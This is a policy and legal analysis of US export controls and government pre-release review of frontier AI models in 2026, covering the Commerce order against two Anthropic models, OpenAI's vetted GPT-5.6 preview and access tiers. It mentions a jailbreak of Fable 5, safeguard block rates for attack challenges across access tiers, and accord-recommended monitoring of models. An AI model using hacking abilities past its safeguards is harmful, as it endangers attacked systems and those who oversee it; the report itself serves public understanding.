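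Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If giving a foreigner in the United States the whole program in that form is not a release, giving them some of a model's answers is unlikely to be one. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. The better argument for those users is that no part of the model leaves the server.

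A model that never leaves the country can still send its answers abroad. The law's definition of technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an American engineer emailed someone overseas detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, that could be an export. It is hard to see why it should matter if a model wrote and sent the same instructions instead.

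This theory covers only dangerous answers, though, and most answers are not dangerous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular kinds of answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that he named no controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all access as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was therefore matters legally too.

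### What BIS had advised

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied the following January that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The rules still applied to controlled software or manuals sent to the customer, and to providers that knew their service would directly assist certain missile programmes or any chemical or biological weapons.

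In a second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS decided that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for their own foreign IT administrators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to the case of a hosted AI model. It concerned customers who used a provider's software on an American server without downloading it. It concluded that the provider was not exporting software, even if the user was a foreign government and the software was a restricted encryption product. DeButts (2014) thought that the three opinions together showed companies how to serve foreign customers online without needing export licences.

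In 2014, BIS left open whether cloud services could involve exports of technology, writing that "there may be export of technology in this context". Commerce can argue that a hosted model differs from earlier cloud services because it can give users knowledge they never had, whereas a company that rents a server to calculate its payroll gets its own data back in a new form. BIS had also warned in 2009 that its answer might change if the facts did.

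That reservation could justify controlling some answers, but not treating every use of a model as an export. Lutnick's order did treat every use as an export, and it made nationality decisive even though BIS had told cloud companies they did not need to ask about it. The three opinions were still on BIS's website when the order arrived, according to Mayer Brown.

Commerce kept its theory when it restored access. Lutnick's partial exemption of 26 June still referred to "deemed exports" of Mythos 5, Axios reported. His 30 June announcement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence also referred to them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

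### The two powers cited in June

One of the two legal powers Lutnick relied on was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, including people with no connection to any intelligence service.

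Officials could argue that a narrower order would not have worked, because a Chinese intelligence officer might use a Danish company's account and Anthropic's checks might not reveal it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person. BIS normally sends is-informed letters about dealings with particular companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). If the chance of diversion through any country justified a licence requirement for all of them, the regulation's list of countries would serve little purpose.

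The other power was section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and one example in the statute is informing a person that they need a licence. This power suits a worldwide order better because it is not limited to military-intelligence users in certain countries. Dawn cited an export-control expert who said the department had never used it before.

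The difficulty is procedural, because under ECRA Commerce is supposed to identify an emerging technology through a process that involves other agencies and public comment. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether he had followed that process, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler later testified that the order had no interagency review, which suggests that Lutnick had not. Commerce listed AI among possible emerging technologies when it asked for comments in 2018, but it was asking about a very broad field and made no finding about the two models.

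Section 744.22 allowed Lutnick to act quickly but was aimed at particular countries. Section 4817 could support a wider control, though through a slower process. Both apply only when there is an export.

Other legal routes would not clearly have worked better. The Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers more kinds of transaction than export law. But Harvard Law Review points out that IEEPA bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could also have published a temporary entry on its control list with technical criteria for every developer, as Mayer Brown suggests. That would have made the rules fairer and clearer, but would not have settled whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

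### Does a public model count as published software?

Section 734.7 of the export rules excludes published software, which, according to Harvard Law Review, gave Anthropic a plausible defence. Fable 5 was on general sale when the order arrived. The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users.

The defence that the software was published has a problem even for Fable 5. Software generally counts as published when the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Anthropic sold the use of Fable 5, but customers could not download the model or share copies, so by that standard it was not published.

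Making this point would somewhat weaken Commerce's own case. If Fable 5 was unpublished because customers never received the software, Commerce would struggle to explain how Anthropic released that software to its foreign customers. The department would have to argue that it was controlling something other than the software, such as the technical knowledge in the model's answers.

### Why the government might still win

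Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote ECRA broadly, and its definition of technology covers information in "intangible form". Officials could argue that a model able to break into computers is exactly the kind of emerging technology Congress had in mind, and that it would be absurd to control a written attack manual but not a model that writes one on request.

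Judges also tend to defer to officials' factual judgements about national security. They would probably hesitate to decide for themselves how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak was, especially if the government's evidence was classified. They have less reason to defer on the meaning of "export", because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

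But a company might not get that far, because ECRA exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. People can usually use that Act to ask a court to overturn an agency decision that was arbitrary or skipped a required procedure. An exporter is mostly left with constitutional claims or the argument that the agency plainly exceeded its powers.

The second kind of claim is very hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to block the placement of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on a US export blacklist because it found no violation of a clear and specific legal limit. An argument that "access" fits poorly within "release" could fail this test even if it is the better reading of the regulations. Commerce's failure to follow the section 4817 process might be a stronger argument, if the court considered that requirement clear enough.

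### Rented computing power

BIS's November rule on remote access also departs from the 2009 advice, but it has a firmer legal basis than the June order because it covers chips that physically go abroad. Whether they need a licence depends on how the data centre will use them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes this as "a logical extension of existing controls". In January, BIS had similarly made licences for chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its remote users, according to the Federal Register notice.

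The rule is more open to challenge when the chips don't move. For example, a Malaysian operator that has owned its chips for two years might start renting them to a company in Shenzhen. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, which fits the usual meaning of the term. WilmerHale, however, sees it as BIS regulating a foreign company's service, and doubts that ECRA supports every part of the rule.

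BIS's claim that its 2023 rule already covered some rented computing power is harder to defend. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about such earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS also asked Congress for new powers, which it would have had less reason to do if it had thought its existing ones were clearly sufficient.

The November rule does little to support the June order. BIS based the rule on the export of chips, and the rule does not treat a foreigner's use of a model in an American data centre as an export.

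### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce most of the power it claimed in June. It would regulate "remote access" separately from exports, so officials would no longer have to show that a user had received any technology. The text in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network, of a controlled item located elsewhere, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

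A Canadian programmer in Seattle who uses a model on a server in Virginia would appear to meet this definition, but an American using it from Lisbon would not, although the June order seemed to cover both. The bill would also let Commerce notify individual companies that they need a licence for remote access. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

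Members of the House spoke mainly about Chinese companies renting chips. Representative Michael Baumgartner also mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations, a category that could include a model like Mythos 5. He described the bill as applying to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the bill's definition names no countries.

Supporters of the bill believed the existing law was inadequate. Mike Lawler, its sponsor, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, said more cautiously that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Their view is awkward for Commerce, particularly because BIS had supported the bill, according to WilmerHale. But it does not prove that Commerce lacked the power, since Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt, and courts give limited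 weight to what later legislators think an earlier law means.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The Legion lawsuit

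Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, came closest to getting a court to rule on the June order. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

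Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. That protection comes from IEEPA, so it would not directly defeat an order based on ECRA.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

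A short-lived order is hard to challenge in court, because the government can lift it and argue that there is nothing left to decide. The government made that argument about computer files for 3D-printed guns after the State Department stopped regulating the files' export, as the Western District of Texas recounts in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Judges can still hear a dispute that is likely to recur but ends too quickly for a ruling. Commerce's warning that it might reimpose the Anthropic controls would have helped Legion argue that its dispute qualified.

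### Are weights and answers speech?

A company could challenge the order under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, even though ECRA limits other claims. It would first have to show that the order restricted speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents come from lawsuits over encryption software that began in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling did not make all controls on code unlawful, and Hoefer concludes from those disputes that the government can control intangible code. Model weights are a harder case because researchers publish and study them, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer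 reads source code.

A model's answers look much more like speech, because they are mostly text that people read. The First Amendment also protects Americans' right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim this protection, so an American customer would be a better plaintiff. The government would reply that it was restricting the ability to break into computers, not the expression of ideas. That is reasonable for exploit code, but the order also stopped Fable 5 from writing poems and explaining tax forms.

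Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even if weights turn out not to be speech. When the government requires a licence for speech, courts generally expect clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Commerce's arrangement with Anthropic has none of these. The department can reimpose the licence requirement without meeting published criteria or offering a hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

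In a 3 August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked the administration whether it intended to use export controls again to restrict foreigners inside the United States, and how that would be consistent with existing law. They also asked what notice and appeal rights affected companies would have.

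## Do new models now need government approval?

No law requires an American developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the executive order behind the government's review process states that it imposes no such requirement. But the companies with the strongest closed models now usually show them to officials before release. In June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, OpenAI also let officials vet the first customers for GPT-5.6. Several analysts therefore call the process de facto licensing.

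### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Concern about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview prompted the order, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. An early draft gave officials up to 90 days with a model before its release. Technology companies wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30. The White House nearly abandoned the plan after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned the president by phone that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

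The order applies to "covered frontier models", but the public cannot tell which models those are. Trump tells the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be covered. The threshold is also classified, though agencies may share their assessments with developers. The definition does not include biological weapons, which the companies' own safety frameworks cover.

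A participating developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The early access is meant partly to help hospitals, banks and utilities fix their software before attackers get a similar tool.

The 30 days come before the first release to any outside partner, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Suppose a developer gives officials a model on 1 March and plans to spend a month testing it with selected customers before releasing it publicly. If officials use the full 30 days, those customers get the model on 31 March and the public gets it at the end of April.

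Under section 3(c) of the order, the review process does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press reads the clause as forbidding that approach, but the wording is narrower than a ban. The order gives officials no new power to license models, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Lutnick could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order.

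### How officials vetted GPT-5.6's customers

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before officials had designed the review process. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to give the model only to a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

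Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the request on 24 June. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. Lutnick, who had signed the Anthropic order, also phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, according to unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*.

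The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI described a process in which it sent names and officials gave feedback. All three accounts could be true if OpenAI withheld access from any customer that officials objected to. OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials turned anyone down.

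The safety case for the delay was mixed. Sol, the strongest of GPT-5.6's three versions, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still defended a phased release on safety grounds, saying that people might combine the model with other tools in ways its tests had missed. But Altman wrote on X that the company had planned an open launch until the government intervened, which suggests that it had not thought a preview necessary.

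The limits also applied to the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as roughly as capable as its previous model, GPT-5.5, so it is hard to see what new danger officials were containing by restricting it. However, OpenAI did report that all three versions got better at hacking when they reasoned for longer.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then widened the preview to customers worldwide and released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

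A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 8 July 2026). The official was probably right about the law, since it was not an offence for OpenAI to launch without approval. But Altman's memo described approval in practice, and Commerce had just shown that it could act against a company that resisted.

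OpenAI accepted the request but objected to the precedent. It said in a statement that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company agreed because the process seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6*. Choosing customers goes beyond testing whether a model is dangerous, because it gives officials a say in which businesses get a head start on their competitors.

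### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but refused to describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the text with these companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

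Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, whom Axios quoted in *Scoop* (2026) on 4 August. They said the framework covers closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

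Officials asked companies for model versions as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more useful, because further training can change a model's abilities. It also makes any delay more expensive, because by then the developer has paid for most of the training and has a product nearly ready to sell.

The framework excludes open models, so developers do not have to show weights to anyone before publishing them. This is an odd gap in a security review, because nobody can recall weights after release. Within days, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

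Secrecy causes particular problems for companies that officials did not brief. Semafor reported concern in the industry that such companies might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Nolan found that smaller developers also feared the process would give established companies a head start. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with weaker models. Those companies would avoid the delay, but they may get less warning when a later model approaches the classified threshold.

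The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies for it on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). A coalition of advocacy groups that disagree on most technology policy also asked the White House to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the administration's approach before writing its own rules for frontier AI.

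On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list of records the government had to give Protect Democracy. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another record is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the one dealing with the framework's legal basis.

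The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny. The first is from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and more than a month before the framework was complete. The last is from 17 September, two weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Officials were therefore still clearing partners long after OpenAI had asked them not to make this a regular practice. The government compiled the list for a lawsuit, which makes it better evidence than anonymous briefings.

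The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists, which is a reasonable ground. It also withheld the framework itself under an exemption for classified national security information. But in August, a White House official defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. That suggests the framework was unclassified at the time, though officials may have classified it later.

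### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord calls for companies to supervise themselves and is separate from the August framework, under which officials examine a model before its release.

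The one-page accord recommends four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It recommends that companies monitor their models during training and use, for example to stop them from breaking into other systems, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. The accord also recommends outside audits and board oversight.

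It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Outside audits were a notable concession by the administration. It had distrusted many of the groups best qualified to do them, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Sacks, who attended the signing, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

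Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent board committee should aim to meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these commitments requires a company to get government approval for a release, but the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its recommendations into law or regulation.

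### Reviews since August

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case since officials completed the framework. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI began a phased rollout on 3 September and that, according to Altman, officials asked for no changes to the model's safeguards.

OpenAI planned to give paying users access to the model within days, despite its "Critical" rating. GPT-5.6 had taken longer to reach the public, although OpenAI rated it less dangerous. The planned wait for the newer model may have been shorter because officials had by then set up a routine and could finish most of their work before launch. OpenAI's own restrictions on the newer model may also have left officials with less to ask for.

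The US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request. A senior US official called it "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

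Anthropic did not give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy does not always keep foreign testers out. But the request shows that officials can influence access for the governments that test a company's models, as well as for its customers.

Much less is known about GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. If the senior official described the policy accurately, US agencies examined all three before their release. Anthropic had also promised in June to give agencies early access to significantly more capable models, and Google had helped shape the framework. Reviews therefore probably took place, but this evidence does not show how long they lasted or whether officials asked for changes. The records in the Protect Democracy case end in September,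 before OpenAI and Anthropic released their November models. CAISI might have published its own findings, but Gizmodo reported that officials told it in June to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that new models now need government approval in effect. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single government step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also argues that the order against Anthropic works as an implicit threat behind every later request.

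People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared the unexplained use of export controls to a "Sword of Damocles" over every developer, and predicted that companies would delay new models as a result.

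The administration can defend the process on several grounds. Models are improving quickly, and officials had a framework ready within 60 days of the order, while Congress has yet to pass a law on the subject. Publishing the cyber tests could show attackers what the government can detect, or help a developer train a model to pass them. One reason given for keeping the text private is that it may need frequent changes. The companies most affected commented on the draft and then agreed to take part. Even the senators who questioned the process in an August letter, published by Senator Schiff's office, accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns.

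Secrecy is much easier to justify for the tests than for the procedure. Chilson accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. The government could publish the time limits, the responsible officials and how it selects trusted partners without revealing any test questions. It could also tell a developer why it objects to a customer.

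Without published criteria, favouritism is hard to detect, and a rejected customer might not learn that officials had considered its name. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or approving a company in which the president's family has invested while delaying its rival. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

Companies would also struggle to appeal. A developer that agrees to a "voluntary" request has no agency decision to challenge in court, as it would if it were refused a licence, and the executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. OpenAI could complain publicly about the GPT-5.6 preview, but it would have had difficulty suing over a restriction it had accepted.

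The record so far suggests that the process is voluntary in law but hard for a leading developer to refuse. OpenAI gave up a planned launch and let officials vet its customers, though it publicly disagreed with the arrangement. In return, it kept its model online for some customers and released it to the public in 13 days. Anthropic argued with officials about a model already on sale, and everyone lost access to it for 19 days. The cases also differ because officials knew of a specific jailbreak in Fable 5 and already distrusted Anthropic, but a developer comparing them would still conclude that cooperating is safer.

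Officials have used this influence sparingly in the cases the public knows about. They let GPT-5.6 go on general sale after less than two weeks and requested no changes to GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. They are not known to have permanently blocked any model. A stricter licensing agency might have been slower. However, the largest companies' agreement is weak evidence that they consented freely, because they have much to lose from a dispute and may benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot read. There would be stronger evidence that companies are free to refuse if a developer declined a review, released its model anyway and faced no retaliation.

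## Who can use the strongest models, and who cannot?

As of December 2026, most customers in supported countries can buy the public version of a leading American model. They need the developer's approval to use its strongest abilities in hacking and biology, and the US government takes part in some of those decisions. Anthropic gives neither kind of access to companies under Chinese control or universities in unsupported countries.

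The table shows the main limit for each of seven users of Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. A user whose limit is listed as "price" only has to pay.

| User | Fable 5.2 (public) | Mythos 5.2 (restricted) |
|---|---|---|
| US bank | Price | Vetting by Anthropic, with US government review for the highest tier |
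| Foreign national employed in the United States | Price, usually paid by the employer | Vetting of the employer |
| British government tester | Price | US government request that American agencies test new models first |
| European hospital | Price | Vetting by Anthropic |
| Biomedical researcher | Safeguards, which send professional biology questions to another model | Vetting under a programme developed with the US government |
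| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Regional policy (ownership rule) | Regional policy (ownership rule) |
| University in Shanghai | Regional policy (location) | Regional policy (location) |

Price is seldom the main obstacle for an organisation. Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2 by the token, a short piece of text. Its lowest rates are $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. At those prices, a bank could have it read five million tokens of code and write a 200,000-token report for $48. Individuals may notice the cost more, because Anthropic's Pro subscribers must buy extra usage credits to use a Mythos model.

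### Banks, employees and hospitals

Business Today (2026) reported that American financial institutions were among the roughly 50 partners that got Mythos Preview in April. A bank that wants Mythos 5.2 now applies through the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which absorbed Project Glasswing in October. The lowest of its three tiers, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation carry out authorised attacks on its own systems. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government.

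The access tier makes a large difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten hacking challenges. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A bank with only Defense Access can therefore use the model to investigate an attack but will struggle to use it to simulate one.

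A foreign engineer at the bank can use whatever the bank has permission to use. The programme's published rules require checks on the organisation and on the person who applies on its behalf, but set no nationality test for the engineer. For Red Team Access, the employer must also confirm that it carries out background checks. The June order targeted foreigners like this engineer, but American colleagues lost both models too, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The Commerce Department has kept open the possibility of reimposing the order. If it did so, and Anthropic could by then sort users by nationality, the engineer would lose access while American colleagues kept it.

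A hospital in Lyon can also apply for Defense Access, since the rules do not reserve the lower tiers for American organisations. As recently as September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. If a hospital relies on an outside security firm, the firm needs separate approval before it can use Mythos for clients. A hospital can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs.

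### Testers and scientists

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos. According to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, the institute found that Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's access has been less certain since US officials asked developers to let American agencies test new models first, and it did not get Mythos 5.1.

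Anthropic's programme accepts government red teams, but it is designed for people who test their own computer systems. The British institute tests the models themselves, preferably before release, so approval after launch would come too late for much of its work.

The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had confirmed that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5. By then Anthropic was already offering a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations.

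The safeguards on the public version of Fable 5 are the first obstacle for a biomedical researcher. When the model came out in June, AI researchers objected that it passed biology and chemistry questions to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. By September, Anthropic had made the biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary questions, but questions about life sciences research and development still went to its Opus models.

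Access to the strongest models can matter a great deal in the laboratory. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many medicines. When outside organisations tested the designs, nearly 50% worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic says is typical for the field.

Researchers can apply to use these abilities through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is similar, but it is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A scientist at a small laboratory without such an agreement would not qualify, even if the work were safe.

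### Where the limits overlap, and where they leave gaps

A Singapore subsidiary that is majority-owned by a Chinese company faces both developers' limits and export controls. Anthropic refuses to serve it because of that ownership. If the subsidiary rents chips from a data centre outside the United States, export law also applies based on its ultimate parent rather than its Singapore address, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

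Each limit restricts something the other does not. Anthropic can keep the subsidiary from using Claude but cannot stop it from running an open-weight model on rented chips. The November export rule restricts the chips, but only above 12 million TPP, and it does not stop the subsidiary from buying ordinary access to a model hosted in the United States. OpenAI's country policy has no ownership rule, so the subsidiary may still be able to use ChatGPT even if Anthropic blocks it from Claude.

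Anthropic does not serve the university in Shanghai because of its location, and no vetting programme changes that. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists "around the world", but its regional policy presumably still excluded those in China. No published export rule prohibits the university from using a hosted model in itself, though export law could apply if the university did military work.

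Governments and developers also restrict different countries. The November chip rule lists Afghanistan as a restricted country, but OpenAI offers its services there. A company in Kabul can therefore subscribe to ChatGPT, while a foreign data centre that wants to rent the same company thousands of H100s may need a US licence to get more chips. The difference is defensible, because a company with that many chips could train its own model, whereas a subscriber gets only answers and OpenAI monitors its use.

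Export controls and developers' safety limits conflict when a developer approves a user whom officials do not. Anthropic included foreign organisations in Project Glasswing so they could repair their software, but the June order then cut them off. The US request about the British institute creates a similar conflict.

### Refusal without a reason

Some refusals are easy to understand. OpenAI shows an error message to users in unsupported countries, and Fable 5 users get a notice when a safeguard blocks a request.

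Anthropic may refuse an organisation access to Mythos without explaining why. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists several possible grounds for refusal. Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the applicant is, or may worry that somebody could divert the model's abilities or that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company promises to email its decision, but does not promise an explanation. An unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days.

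The uncertainty is greatest for Specialized Access, because the US government takes part in the review. An Italian grid operator that failed to get it might not know whether to improve its security, provide better evidence of its identity, or ask its government to speak to US officials.

### How allies responded

Allied governments objected to the June order almost immediately. The leaders of the G7, seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both Anthropic models were offline. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

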